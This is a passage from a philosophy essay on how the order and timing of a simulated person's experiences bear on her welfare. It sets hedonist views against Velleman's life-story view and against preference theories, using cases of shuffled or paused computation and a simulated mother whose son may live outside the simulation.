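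Hedonists can reject all this by arguing that our preference for improvement is a mistake. Daily Philosophy's *Happy Endings* suggests that people comparing an improving life with a declining one may look mainly at the part that matches their own age, and from the midpoint onwards the improving life does contain more happiness. Or they may imagine adults' joys and miseries as more intense than children's, despite being told to treat them as equal. Velleman replies that people who prefer the improving life don't give these reasons when asked. They say that a life that gets better is better, other things being equal. But people often can't tell what influences their judgements, so their explanations are weak evidence.

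The shuffled day allows a cleaner comparison than Velleman's two lives. In an ordinary life, moving a success from youth to old age also changes what the person remembers and hopes for at each stage, and so changes how she feels. In the shuffled day, every memory and hope stays the same while the timetable of the computation changes. It is hard to believe that this change alone could make the day worse. Anyone who agrees must think either that the person's lived order is internal or that a trend has no value of its own, and Velleman could accept both claims.

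Some creatures' lives may have no story that reordering could spoil. Velleman argues that a cow can't think of itself as lasting through time and so can't care about a sequence of good and bad moments. He concludes that a cow's moments don't add up to anything, not even zero. On this view, shuffling a simulated cow's life couldn't make it better or worse as a whole, because it has no value as a whole. But a week of pain would then be worse for the cow than a single moment of the same pain only in that it contains more moments that are bad for it. This gives hedonists good reason to prefer adding up the value of the cow's moments. Velleman himself accepts such a sum for a human being who stays half-conscious and inactive from birth to death, since that life has almost no story.

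### Children inside and outside the simulation

According to many theories of welfare, how well a life goes depends partly on things the person never experiences. On preference theories, a life goes better when the person gets what she wants. On objective-list theories, goods such as achievement and close relationships make a life better in themselves. The Global Priorities Institute notes that the leading theories may agree about most actual lives and disagree sharply only about very unusual ones, such as a life spent counting blades of grass. A life with a century's gap in it is also unusual enough for the theories to disagree about it.

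Suppose the simulated person wants to see her six-year-old son grow up, and the computer stops for a century between M1 and M2. If her son is part of the same simulation, he stops when she does, so he is still six in M2 and she can watch him grow up. But if he lives outside the simulation, he grows up and dies while the computer is stopped.

| Where her son is | What happens to him during the gap | Her wish to see him grow up |
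|---|---|---|
| In the same simulation | He stops with her | Can still come true |
| In a separate simulation | He may stop, or grow up without her | Depends on the other timetable |
| In the computer's world | He grows old and dies | Fails |

If she can telephone her son from inside the simulation, she will find out that something is wrong when he doesn't answer. To keep M2 as it was, the operator has to hide his death from her or fake the calls. She then goes on happily planning his seventh birthday, decades after he died. A hedonist has to say that the gap hasn't harmed her, but a preference theorist can say that it has harmed her a great deal.

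If she only wants her son to have a good life, her wish may have come true without her knowledge while the machine was off. But if she wants to see that life or help him, the gap has made this impossible.

The gap can't make her worse off during the century itself if she doesn't exist then. According to Velleman, some philosophers think that future events can make a person worse off now by preventing what she now wants. On that view, her life was already going worse in M1 because her wish was going to fail. Velleman finds this counterintuitive, since nobody says that a man with an unhappy childhood was better off at the time because his hopes later came true. But he allows that facts she doesn't experience may affect how well off she is at a particular moment. So he could say that she is worse off in M2, when her son is already dead, or that the gap harms her life as a whole without making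 any single moment worse.

Finding new things to want may not repair the damage. Suppose the operator tells her the truth, and she eventually becomes devoted to a child inside the simulation. From day to day, she may be as well off as she would have been with her son. Velleman would still allow that her life is worse than one in which she had raised him, because fulfilling one's original hopes may make a better life story than abandoning and replacing them.

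The way the computer produces the moments can also damage achievements and relationships inside a closed simulation. Suppose she teaches her simulated son to swim in M1, and he swims across the pool in M4. She taught him if the computer worked through the lesson before it produced M4, even if the gap between them was centuries long. But if M4 came about by luck, as it would with five unconnected machines, he can swim but she didn't teach him, although she is just as proud.

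Some people may also want the timing of their experiences to match events outside, as one commenter suggests in the online discussion of Mogensen's work on felt duration. The commenter finds this preference odd but is still inclined to care about it. It can be an ordinary one, since a person might want to be thinking of her brother during his funeral, or to celebrate the new year at the same instant as her friends. A delay of an hour can frustrate such a wish as much as a delay of a century. In the shuffled day, if the second computer begins while her son in the outside world is still a child, M4 is the only moment of hers that overlaps with his childhood. If she wanted to share breakfast time with him, M4 doesn't satisfy that wish, because it comes from a different part of her day.

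She might even want the computer to run her day in order for no further reason. Some preference theorists count only wishes about one's own life, and it isn't clear whether a wish about the order of a computer's processing qualifies. Parfit compares caring about keeping the same brain to wanting to keep one's own wedding ring instead of an exact copy. He says a mild preference of this kind isn't irrational, but a strong one would be. The same seems true of wanting her day to be run in order, as long as nobody outside the simulation is waiting for her.
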